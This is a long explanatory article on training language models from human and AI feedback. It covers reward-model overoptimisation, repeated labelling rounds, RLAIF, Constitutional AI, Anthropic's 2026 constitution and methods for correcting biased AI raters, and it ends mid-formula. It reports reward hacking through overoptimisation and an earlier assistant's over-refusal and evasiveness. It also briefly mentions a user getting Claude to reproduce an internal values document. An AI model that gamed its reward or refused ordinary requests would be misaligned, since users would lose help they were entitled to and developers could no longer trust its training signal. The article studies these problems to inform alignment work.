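Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels both reduced overoptimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the quality reached at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their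 settings.

Methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO, don't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too. Its gold standard was how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses.

These curves measure the gap between a reward model and its labeller, but not the gap between the labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work.

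### What repeated rounds recover

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of fresh labels. Suppose a developer divides a run that covers a distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round covers d/k and contributes

(d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)).

Adding up the k rounds gives the original gold reward plus β × d × log k. With the same invented numbers and d = 20, the gold reward is about 5.0 after one round, 8.5 after two and 12.0 after four. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each extra round helps less. The formula must fail at some point, since it puts no limit on the gain from splitting the run into more rounds.

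Fresh labels would not remove every kind of error. A reward model scores some responses too high by chance, and optimisation favours those responses. Gao and colleagues expect the resulting loss to remain, and a new reward model would have chance errors of its own.

Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds directly, using a policy with 410 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model on those labels and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps.

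In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at similar divergences, provided the policy restarted from the supervised model each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

The best results came from training each reward model on all the labels collected so far. By the fourth round there were four times as many labels as in the first, so part of the gain came from quantity. But reward models trained only on the newest 1,000 prompts also did much better than the first-round model, which had the same amount of data. Recent labels were therefore more useful than the same number of labels on the starting model's responses.

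The policy's starting point in each round also mattered. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though the reward models were improving. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses after so much training. Blending the old and new policies worked better on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Fresh labels can correct a reward model, but they may come too late for a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one. Restarting is safer, although it discards the previous round's policy training. Bai and colleagues had also restarted their policy each time.

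Both the prediction and the test relied on a gold model that applies one standard consistently. Human raters disagree and make mistakes, and their standards may shift between rounds, so human labels could recover less.

### What fresh labels cost

For the 2017 Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day of computing cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels, which took five hours of work, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Labels for language models cost much more. Lambert gives a figure of $500,000 for a smaller contract. Repeated rounds also add delay, because each round has to wait for a new batch of labels.

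The alternative is to buy more labels at the start, but their value falls quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons in a simplified setting:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, σ is the spread of true rewards among responses, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this setting the labels carry no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than the best relevant response among those 2M. When rewards follow a normal distribution, the best of N responses beats the average by about σ√(2 log N), which grows very slowly with N.

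In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard, the highest gold reward a policy reached rose roughly in line with √(log M). When M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) grows by only 40%. The formula can also guide how far to train, since allowing a KL divergence much larger than log(pM) adds a risk of overoptimisation without raising the limit.

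The proof assumes the developer chooses every pair before seeing any labels, so the limit doesn't apply to labelling during training. Aouad and colleagues leave that case and tests on human labels to future work.

Labelling during training can still waste effort if people label whatever responses the policy produces. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes this as the usual approach and a cause of inefficiency. Newer methods encourage the policy to try responses whose reward is uncertain. Christiano and colleagues used an early version of this idea by showing people the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than choosing pairs at random.

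In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report much better results from a recent version. They update the reward model and the policy as each new set of choices arrives, and use the reward model's uncertainty to decide what to explore. With Gemma language models, their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. The method also changes the reinforcement learning step, so the timing of the labels may account for only part of the reduction. They expect the advantage to grow to a thousandfold, with 1 million labels matching 1 billion, but they extrapolate this from much smaller runs.

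## Replacing human raters with a language model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows RLHF's procedure, but a language model supplies the preference labels or scores. The labeling model can compare two responses in seconds, and a developer can ask it for new labels whenever the policy changes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. The term RLAIF first appeared in a 2022 Anthropic paper on Constitutional AI, and people began to use the two names interchangeably. Interconnects' *Beyond human data* explains that AI feedback is the general method and Constitutional AI is one way of using it.

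### How a model produces a preference label

The labelling prompt in Lee and colleagues' experiments contained, in order, instructions describing the task, sometimes a few worked examples, a text with two candidate responses, and a cue such as "Preferred Response=". The researchers took the probabilities the model gave to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to add up to 1. If the model gave "1" a probability of 0.56 and "2" a probability of 0.14, the label recorded an 80% preference for the first response, whereas a human rater usually supplies only a choice.

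These probabilities depend partly on the order of the responses. To reduce this effect, Lee and colleagues showed the rater each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. Suppose a rater would favour response A with 73% probability if order made no difference, but leans strongly towards whichever response comes first. It might give A 95% when A comes first and 27% when A comes second. The average is 61%, so the label still favours A, though less clearly than it should. If the lean were very strong, every average would be close to 50% and the labels would carry almost no information.

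Lee and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on pairs of summaries that people had already compared. The smallest model's choices depended far more on the order of the two summaries than the larger models' choices did.

| Rater | Agreement with the human label | Chose the same position in both orders | Position favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (largest) | 78.0% | 18% | first, 94% of the time |
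| PaLM 2 S | 73.8% | 21% | second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 XS (smallest) | 62.7% | 56% | second, 99% of the time |

Comparing the model's 78% with the 73–77% agreement among human raters on the same dataset overstates how well the model did, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident. On Anthropic's public dialogue data, where they applied no such filter, the best agreement was 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

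The prompt's wording mattered less than the model's size. Asking the rater to reason about the two summaries before choosing, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, raised agreement from 76.1% to 77.5%. Adding detailed instructions like those given to human raters raised it to 78.0%. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and a prompt with eight of them cut agreement on summaries to 69.8%.

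Developers then train a reward model on the labels, as in RLHF. If the label is a probability p that the first response is better, and Δ is the first response's score minus the second's, the loss is

loss = −p × log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) × log(1 − σ(Δ))

The loss is smallest when σ(Δ) = p, so for an 80% label the best score difference is log 4, or about 1.39. A label that records only which response is better corresponds to p = 1, and then a larger difference always lowers the loss. Labels that record a degree of preference therefore make the reward model less likely to exaggerate small differences in quality.

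A developer can also do without the reward model. In Lee and colleagues' direct version of RLAIF, the rater scores each response from 1 to 10 while the policy is training. The score is an average weighted by the probability the rater gives to each number:

score = Σ i × P(i), for i from 1 to 10

If the rater gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1, which the software then rescales to lie between −1 and 1. The rater scores the policy's current responses, so there is no reward model to go out of date. But it has to run on every response the policy produces in training, so Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model to save compute.

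Switching from comparisons to scores can change what the policy learns, even with the same rater. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that the ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for both human and AI raters.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. It learned this because crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) instead wanted a model that would decline harmful requests and explain why. For *Constitutional AI*, they wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, which they called a constitution, and had language models apply them.

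The researchers started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, and which usually complied with harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model what was harmful about its answer, and it replied that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against the hacking. They ran four rounds of critique and revision on each prompt, drawing a principle at random for each round.

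The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller changes. Bai and colleagues found that many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. In one sequence about shoplifting, the second critique called the revised answer perfect, but the fourth objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing suggested that a child was asking. Large models did almost as well when asked to revise without a critique first, as scored by a preference model trained on human labels. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

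The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. This gave them a starting policy that was already less harmful.

The next stage used AI preference labels. The new model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A separate language model, usually one that had only been pretrained, then received a multiple-choice question containing the conversation, one principle and the two responses. One principle was to choose the response that was less harmful and more like what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The probabilities this second model assigned to the two options became the label. Choosing a principle at random for each comparison produced a more robust reward model than using the same principle throughout.

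In another version, the rater reasoned step by step before it chose. It had usually settled on one option by the end of its reasoning, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues therefore limited every probability to between 40% and 60%. This limit preserves which response the rater preferred, but it reduces the score difference that minimizes the loss given above from about 4.6 for a 99% label to about 0.4 for a 60% label.

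### Which labels stayed human, and how people rated the result

AI labels covered only harmlessness. The reward model was trained on 182,831 of them and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people supplied about 43% of its training data. The helpful model had also been trained on human labels. It wrote the original answers, the critiques and the revisions, and it was the rater in the step-by-step version. People wrote about 14% of the prompts for reinforcement learning, and models wrote the rest. Bai and colleagues expected that developers could eventually train for helpfulness without human labels too, but left that to future work.

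Crowd workers judged the finished models by chatting with two at a time and choosing between their responses at every turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are used in chess, where the gap between two players' scores predicts how often each will win. Models trained on AI labels scored higher on harmlessness than those trained on human harmlessness labels. They were also less harmful at any given level of helpfulness and were almost never evasive.

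A change in instructions confounded the comparison between human and AI raters. Workers in the final test had to prefer a response that engaged with the question over an evasive one if the two were equally harmless. The competing model was trained on human labels from an earlier period, when workers simply chose the more harmless response. It had learned to be evasive and was now marked down for it, and its harmlessness score even fell late in training. The experiment shows that a language model can turn new principles into useful labels without another round of human labelling, but it can't show whether people following the new instructions would have produced better labels.

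Models trained for too long became overoptimised. They responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were valued as they were and that it was there to listen. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve. With human raters, this correction would have required new instructions and a new set of labels.

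Bai and colleagues also warn that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy a model that people have not thoroughly tested or observed. Human raters read a large sample of a model's outputs, so a developer who replaces them may lose the chance that one of them will notice something wrong.

### AI and human labels on the same responses

Lee and colleagues directly compared human and AI feedback, a comparison Constitutional AI had left open. They started with pairs of Reddit summaries and of helpful and harmless dialogue responses that humans had already compared, and had PaLM 2 L label the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. All the reward models and policies used PaLM 2 XS. Human evaluators then ranked the trained policies' responses for summaries and helpful dialogue.

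The table gives the percentage of cases in which they preferred the first model named. The last column gives an estimate of that percentage if the responses had been the same length. "Starting model" means the supervised model before reinforcement learning.

| Task and comparison | Preferred | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels over starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels over starting model | 73% | 61% |
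| Summaries: AI labels over human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels over starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels over starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels over human labels | 52% | 50% |

Labels from human raters and labels from a language model produced policies that evaluators liked about equally. Both policies learned to write longer summaries, averaging a little over 160 characters compared with 132 for the starting model. Adjusting for length removes more than half of each policy's lead over the starting model on summaries, but this is an estimate that relies on a simple statistical model of how length affects people's choices.

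For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged each response separately. They rated as harmless 88% of responses from the model trained on AI labels, 76% from the model trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. These percentages don't measure usefulness, since a model that refused every request would score 100%.

The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human preferences than those trained on human labels. Their accuracy was 74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpful dialogue. Yet the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model did equally well. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect how useful it is in training, and that human evaluation of the finished policy is the better test.

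The main strength of this design is that almost nothing differed except the labels. But other researchers had collected the human labels earlier, so the experiment doesn't compare an AI rater with people who judge the current policy throughout training. The tasks were also ones that most people can judge without special knowledge. Lee and colleagues say that the judgments of trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

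They also tested whether human and AI labels work better together. A reward model trained on both sets of summary labels produced a policy that evaluators preferred to the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant. Other ways of combining the labels might do better, such as having people label only the pairs the AI rater is unsure about.

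### When the rater is no larger than the policy

In the main experiments, the rater was much larger than the policy it helped to train. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a rater the same size as the policy, PaLM 2 XS. Although this rater often chose between summaries by their order, evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting model 68% of the time, or 59% after the adjustment for length. A rater that makes many errors can still be useful if the errors mostly cancel out across tens of thousands of labels.

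Direct scoring with the same small rater did better. Evaluators preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 74% of the time (65% adjusted), and to the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time (56% adjusted). Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model may lose some of the rater's judgment when it learns from the labels, and that it goes out of date as the policy changes.

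On helpful dialogue, the rater that gave direct scores was the same checkpoint (saved version of the model) as the starting policy. Evaluators preferred the trained policy 66% of the time, so the model had improved by training on its own scores, without a larger model to learn from.

### How much of the gain comes from a stronger critic

Many open-source developers train their models on feedback from a far more capable model. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether the feedback itself was responsible for the gains. In the usual pipeline, a model first learns to imitate answers written by a teacher, often GPT-3.5, and then trains on preference labels from a stronger critic, such as GPT-4. Any improvement in the second step could come from preference learning, or just from using a critic that is more capable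 than the teacher.

To separate the two, they trained several open models on prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. One group learned to imitate GPT-3.5's answers on 10% of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preference labels for the other 90%. Another group learned to imitate GPT-4's answers on all the prompts, with no preference labels. They also repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4.

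Preference labels helped the models that had learned from GPT-3.5, often raising their win rate over a fixed baseline by more than 10 percentage points. But simply imitating GPT-4 matched or beat the full pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers to imitate and the preference labels, the labels added little or nothing.

This was surprising, because the evaluation should have favoured the models trained on preferences. The same model, with the same prompt, acted as both critic and final judge, so the preference-trained models had been trained on the same kind of judgment that was later used to score them.

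Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation using a simulation with 100 possible responses. The teacher's responses rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Imitation moves the student directly to the teacher's level. Preference labels can only compare responses the student already writes, few of which are good. RLHF's formula for the best policy has the same limitation, because it only reweights responses the reference policy already writes.

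The base model also made a difference. Llama 7B, a small model from Meta, gained little from GPT-4's labels, while Mistral 7B gained a lot. To test whether Llama's responses were the cause, Sharma and colleagues swapped the two models' preference data. Llama's win rate was 47.6% with Mistral's data and 45.0% with its own, while Mistral's was 68.5% with Llama's data and 71.1% with its own. How well a model learned from preferences seemed to depend more on the model itself than on which model's responses the critic had compared.

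GPT-4 or Claude judged the results of these experiments, which is a narrower gold standard than Lee and colleagues used. The win rates therefore measure how well each model matched its critic's preferences, and people might have ranked the models differently. Sharma and colleagues also caution against applying their finding to human feedback. People often find it hard to write an excellent answer but can recognise one, so their preferences can teach a model more than their demonstrations do. A strong language model, however, writes good answers easily, and having it compare two answers may even cost more than having it write one, because it has to read both.

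A stronger critic could explain part of Lee and colleagues' result on summaries. Their starting model had learned from summaries by Reddit users, and evaluators preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to those 79% of the time. A policy that imitated the summaries of the critic, PaLM 2 L, might have done as well. But a stronger critic can't explain the result on helpful dialogue with direct scoring, because there the critic was the starting model itself. Imitating its own typical answers would have barely changed the model, so AI feedback can add something beyond imitation, at least in that setting.

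The two studies are relevant to different developers. Developers with access to a much stronger model should test whether training their own model to copy its answers is enough before they build a preference pipeline. Developers whose models are already among the strongest can't do this, because they have no better model to copy.

### Scoring against a rubric

A rater asked for an overall preference must decide what matters. A rubric lists the criteria, and an AI judge marks the response on each one. The reward can then be the share of available points that the response earns.

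For the user panicking about a presentation, a rubric might give three points for acknowledging the stress, two for suggesting something useful to do that evening, two for asking what worries the user most, and one for brevity. The response that recommends a practice run and an early night would earn six of the eight points, a reward of 0.75. The one that tells the user to stop overthinking would earn only the point for brevity, a reward of about 0.13.

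Unlike ordinary preference labels, rubrics make the reasons for a score visible. People can check the judge's answers item by item, and a developer can change one weight without collecting new labels. However, a good quality missing from the rubric adds nothing to the score, and the weights are value judgments even when they seem objective.

Splitting up the judgment also lets different people decide different parts of it. For human labelling, Coyne recommends that designers split a task into dimensions and choose suitable raters for each. In a medical rubric, doctors could write the items on dosage and patients the items on tone, and the AI judge would apply both.

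### What people still supply

Even when a language model produces every preference label, people contribute to the process in other ways.

- They write the principles or rubrics. Bai and colleagues say that they chose their 16 principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a larger set of stakeholders should revise them.
- They write prompts and worked examples. The harmful prompts for Constitutional AI began with 42,496 that crowd workers had written while trying to provoke bad behaviour. A model used some of these as examples to generate another 140,335.
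- They often provide seed labels, a first set from which an AI rater learns. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, describes human labelling as the initial work that makes later automation possible. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) tests a version of this, in which a small model trains on labelled data and then labels a much larger unlabelled set.
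- They produce the rater's own training data. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and many raters have also been through instruction tuning or RLHF.
- They build validation sets. Bai and colleagues checked whether models could recognise better answers on 438 comparisons that researchers had written and ranked. Lee and colleagues chose their labelling prompts by measuring agreement with 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task.

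People also judged the finished policies in both of those projects. AI feedback therefore moves human judgment to earlier and later stages but can't remove the need for it entirely, since the rater has to be trustworthy before anyone relies on its labels. If another AI system checks the rater, that system needs checking too, so eventually someone has to compare a model's judgments with a standard that people accept.

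The amount of human work can still fall sharply, because sixteen principles take far less time to write than 182,831 labels. Outsiders can also read and criticise the principles. But a badly worded principle can affect every comparison that uses it, while a careless human rater spoils only some of the labels.

### Anthropic's constitution in 2026

Anthropic continued to use the method in its products. Its earlier post *Claude's Constitution* describes the assistant Claude as trained with Constitutional AI. The post says that human feedback previously determined the model's values implicitly, through workers' choices between outputs.

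On 21 January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution. It is far longer than the original list of 16 principles, at over 35,000 tokens according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). Part of its content was already public because late in 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, had got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about the model's values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used it in training.

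Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, also reports that Anthropic is moving away from training Claude to follow a simple list of principles. The new document gives more room to reasoning about principles. It still keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons, as Azar (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

Anthropic still uses AI feedback in training. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the constitution to produce synthetic data that Anthropic can use to train future versions. This data includes conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. The rankings play the same role as the AI preference labels of 2022, but the rater now works from a long description of the character Anthropic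 wants the model to have.

Language models have also begun to help write the principles themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, alongside the two lead authors and other named people. The credit doesn't show how much the models wrote or which suggestions people accepted, but it does mean that the principles are no longer purely human work, even if Anthropic's staff remain responsible for them.

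Anthropic says that Claude ranks responses for training, but doesn't give the share of preference data that comes from these rankings. The published principles show outsiders which responses the AI rater is supposed to favor. Outsiders would also need the number of human and AI labels, the subjects each set covered and the weight each had in training to know how much the AI rater influenced the finished model.

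## When the AI rater disagrees with people

A reward model trained on AI labels converges on the AI rater's preferences. Where these differ from people's preferences, adding more AI labels moves the policy closer to what the AI rater prefers instead of what people prefer. The damage depends more on whether the AI rater's errors consistently favor the same kinds of responses than on how often it is wrong.

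### Random errors and a lean

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy writes them equally often. Let p be the share of labels that favour A. With enough labels, the Bradley–Terry score difference settles at log(p / (1 − p)), because at that value the model predicts p. The best policy under the KL penalty then multiplies the starting odds by the exponential of the score difference divided by τ, so

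odds of A after training = (p / (1 − p))^(1/τ)

With τ = 0.1, training raises the odds in the labels to the tenth power.

| Who labels | Labels favouring A | Odds in the labels | Odds after training | A's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 1.50 | 57.7 | 98% |
| AI rater with random errors | 56% | 1.27 | 11.2 | 92% |
| AI rater with a lean | 45% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 12% |

The rater with random errors copies people's choices but flips 20% of them. It favours A 56% of the time, either by copying a vote for A (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) or by flipping a vote for B (0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08). Random flips move p towards 50%, but not past it unless the rater flips more than half the labels, so the policy still prefers A, but less strongly. Lowering τ to about 0.06 would bring A back to 98%.

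The leaning rater might favour longer answers, and B might be the longer of the two. Its lean lowers p from 60% to 45%, which is below half, and training turns that modest shift into a near-reversal. Lowering τ makes the result worse here, and at 0.06 A's share drops to about 3%.

Collecting more labels from the leaning rater doesn't help either. The chance that a majority favours A, the answer people prefer, falls from about 13% with 100 labels to practically zero with 10,000. A majority of 100 human labels would favour A about 97% of the time, so those 100 labels are a better guide to what people want than any number from this rater.

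Human labels also vary randomly, and this variation affects training. Dubois, Li and colleagues built *AlpacaFarm* (2023) to simulate RLHF with AI raters in place of people. They had to make the simulated raters more variable before training reproduced the overoptimisation seen with human labels. A developer who tests a training method on a perfectly consistent AI rater may therefore underestimate how badly it will overoptimise with people.

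AI raters are usually judged by how often they agree with people, but this measure doesn't distinguish random errors from a consistent bias. The rater with random errors disagrees with people on 20% of labels. The biased rater can reverse people's preference by disagreeing on only 15%, provided that every disagreement favours B. A developer who picked the rater with the higher agreement would therefore choose the biased one.

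### How often people and AI raters disagree

People often disagree with one another. In three early RLHF projects at OpenAI and Anthropic, agreement between raters, or between raters and researchers, ranged from 63% to 77%. An AI rater could therefore be as good as a typical person and still disagree with any given person on a quarter or more of comparisons.

For *Peering Through Preferences*, four people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 compared the same 500 pairs of answers to general instructions. GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority view of three of the people about as often as the fourth person did (60.5% versus 62.7%).

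Neither came very close, though. Raters earned half a point when either they or the majority, but not both, called a pair equal. People called about 31% of pairs equal. If the majority labels contained a similar share of ties, a rater who always answered "equal" would have scored about 65%, better than both.

GPT-3.5's ratings produced ties on 47% of pairs. Some of these ties reflected position bias rather than caution, because the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the model's choice changed. They left ties out of training because ties carry no information for a reward model trained on comparisons.

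The format of the question also matters. When people and GPT-3.5 rated single answers from 1 to 7, the model's ratings differed from the mean of three people's ratings by 0.9 points on average, while a fourth person's differed by 1.08. But the model gave the top mark to fewer than 5% of answers, while people gave it to a large share.

The researchers then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's rankings and another on its ratings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When human evaluators ranked the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, the gain in win rate was 11.2 percentage points for the rankings model and 5.3 for the ratings model. When evaluators rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points. Training on rankings therefore produced about twice the gain of training on ratings when people ranked the answers, but a slightly smaller gain when they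 rated them.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and results vary with the task and the rater. For example, Lee and colleagues found agreement rates of 69% to 78% for their largest model. More recently, *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared three small trained reward models with the labels in a public preference dataset, which the paper treats as human labels, and found agreement of 66%, 74% and 82%.

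AI raters also disagree with each other. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models label the same responses. Two models from the Qwen3 family agreed 62% of the time on dialogue, and a Qwen3 model agreed with one of OpenAI's open models 78% of the time on summaries. Changing the AI rater can therefore change as many labels as replacing a person with an AI rater.

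Earlier research has found that AI judges tend to favour longer answers, the answer shown first and answers like their own. These biases are common but not universal. In *Peering Through Preferences*, for example, the answers GPT-3.5 preferred were not longer on average than those it rejected. A developer therefore has to measure a particular rater's bias on a particular task, which requires some labels from people.

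### Estimating the error and subtracting it

Those human labels can also correct the lean. Suppose each prompt has a concise answer and a padded one. The leaning AI rater labels 10,000 such pairs and favours the concise answer in 45% of them. People and the AI rater both label 400 pairs drawn at random from the same source. People favour the concise answer in 61% of these, and the AI rater in 46%. The AI rater's figure is 15 points too low on those 400 pairs, so the developer adds 15 points to the 45% and gets an estimate of 60%.

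Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. In a slightly more general form,

corrected share = human share on the 400 + λ × (AI share on the 10,000 − AI share on the 400)

With λ = 1 this is the calculation above, 61 + (45 − 46) = 60, and with λ = 0 it ignores the AI labels. The AI rater has the same lean on both sets, so the difference in brackets is zero on average, and the estimate is unbiased for any λ, however large the lean.

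How often the AI rater agrees with people on individual pairs determines how many human labels the method saves. If they disagree on 25% of pairs, the corrected estimate with λ = 1 has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would give about the same standard error, so the 10,000 AI labels don't make the estimate any more precise. This is because the correction is itself estimated from 400 pairs, and every disagreement makes it noisier.

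For comparisons as close as these, subtracting the full error helps only when people and the AI rater disagree on less than about a quarter of pairs. Many measured disagreement rates are higher. A smaller λ gives a more precise estimate from the same data. At a λ of about 0.5, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, which would otherwise take about 550 human labels.

### Correcting the training loss

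Xia and colleagues apply the subtraction to DPO, in a method they call debiased DPO (DDPO). It minimises

average loss on the AI labels − average, over the human-labelled pairs, of w × (loss with the AI label − loss with the human label)

The second part is zero when the two labels on a pair agree. When they disagree, it replaces the influence of the AI label with that of the human label.

The weight w adjusts for human labels collected on another model's responses, as in a public dataset. It is the probability that the model that generated the responses in the AI-labelled data would generate those two responses, divided by the probability that the other model would. If the first model is twice as likely to generate each response, the pair gets a weight of four.

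Their guarantee requires that Bradley–Terry scores describe human preferences, that a policy the developer can train represents those scores, and that both models give a reasonable probability to the same responses. The gap between the trained policy and the best one is then at most proportional to

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, v the complexity of the set of possible policies and ν the rate at which human and AI labels disagree. More AI labels reduce only the first term. The second would be √(v/n) for human labels alone, so a disagreement rate of 25% halves it, as if there were four times as many human labels. That overstates the saving. The bound leaves out constant factors, and in the example above the full correction saved nothing at the same disagreement rate.

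To test DDPO, Xia and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in preference datasets to imitate an AI rater, then restored the original labels on a random 20% of the pairs. In another test, a small language model supplied the AI labels and a larger one took the place of human raters. The table gives win rates against a different fixed baseline for each task, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

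| Task | Source of the "human" labels | DPO on all labels, uncorrected | DDPO | DPO with every label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | People | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | People | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as AI rater | Larger Qwen3 model | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

A sentiment classifier judged the reviews, GPT-4o-mini judged the next two tasks, and the larger Qwen3 model judged the last.

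The gains are large, but the experiments with random flips don't test the problem the method was designed for. Flipping 40% of labels in the two-response example would leave 52% favouring A, and the policy would still choose A 69% of the time. The errors in the last row come from a real model, so they may well lean in one direction. In that row, the correction closed about 60% of the gap between uncorrected training and training on correct labels, compared with about 90% for summaries and dialogue with random flips.

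None of these comparisons includes a policy trained only on the human-labelled fifth of the data, so the results show that correcting the AI labels is better than trusting them, but not that it is better than using no AI labels. Flipping 40% of the labels also puts the disagreement rate well above the level at which the full correction stopped being worthwhile in the 400-pair example.

Xia and colleagues' other method, debiased identity preference optimisation (DIPO), estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the reference policy's. It doesn't assume Bradley–Terry scores. The AI rater judges fresh responses during training, and the method subtracts the rater's weighted average error on the human-labelled pairs.

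DIPO uses the probability of each human-labelled response under the model that wrote it, which often has to be estimated. In DIPO's guarantee, the error in that estimate is multiplied by the error in the AI rater's preference probabilities, so errors of 0.2 and 0.1 contribute only 0.02. Xia and colleagues also prove that no standard estimator is more precise than DIPO when AI labels are plentiful. But that proof assumes that the AI rater's probabilities approach people's as the data grow, which would not happen if the rater had a persistent bias.

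DIPO's results were weaker. On summaries it raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, while training on correct labels reached 85.3%. A simpler method that used the mixed labels without correction reached 73.1%. Giving the human labels extra weight raised DIPO's figure to 77.6%. In this test the "human" labels came from a small language model, which also judged the results.

### Accepting some bias to reduce noise

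Frankel and colleagues prove that the error variance of an unbiased correction never falls below S/n, however many AI labels the developer adds. The number of human labels is n, and S is the variation in human judgments that the AI rater's judgments don't predict. In the example with 400 human labels, even unlimited AI labels would leave a standard error of about 2.1 points.

Their method, ABC-Align, goes below this floor by allowing some bias. Each training step calculates three gradients, which are the directions in which the labels would change the model. One comes from the human labels, one from the AI labels on the same pairs, and one from the AI labels on the large pool. The update is

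a × (human) + b × (AI, large pool) + (1 − a − b) × (AI, same pairs)

If a is 1, the update is unbiased, and if a is 0, it follows the AI rater entirely. In between, a fraction 1 − a of the AI rater's bias remains. The value of b affects only the noise. With a very large pool of AI labels, the best value of a is

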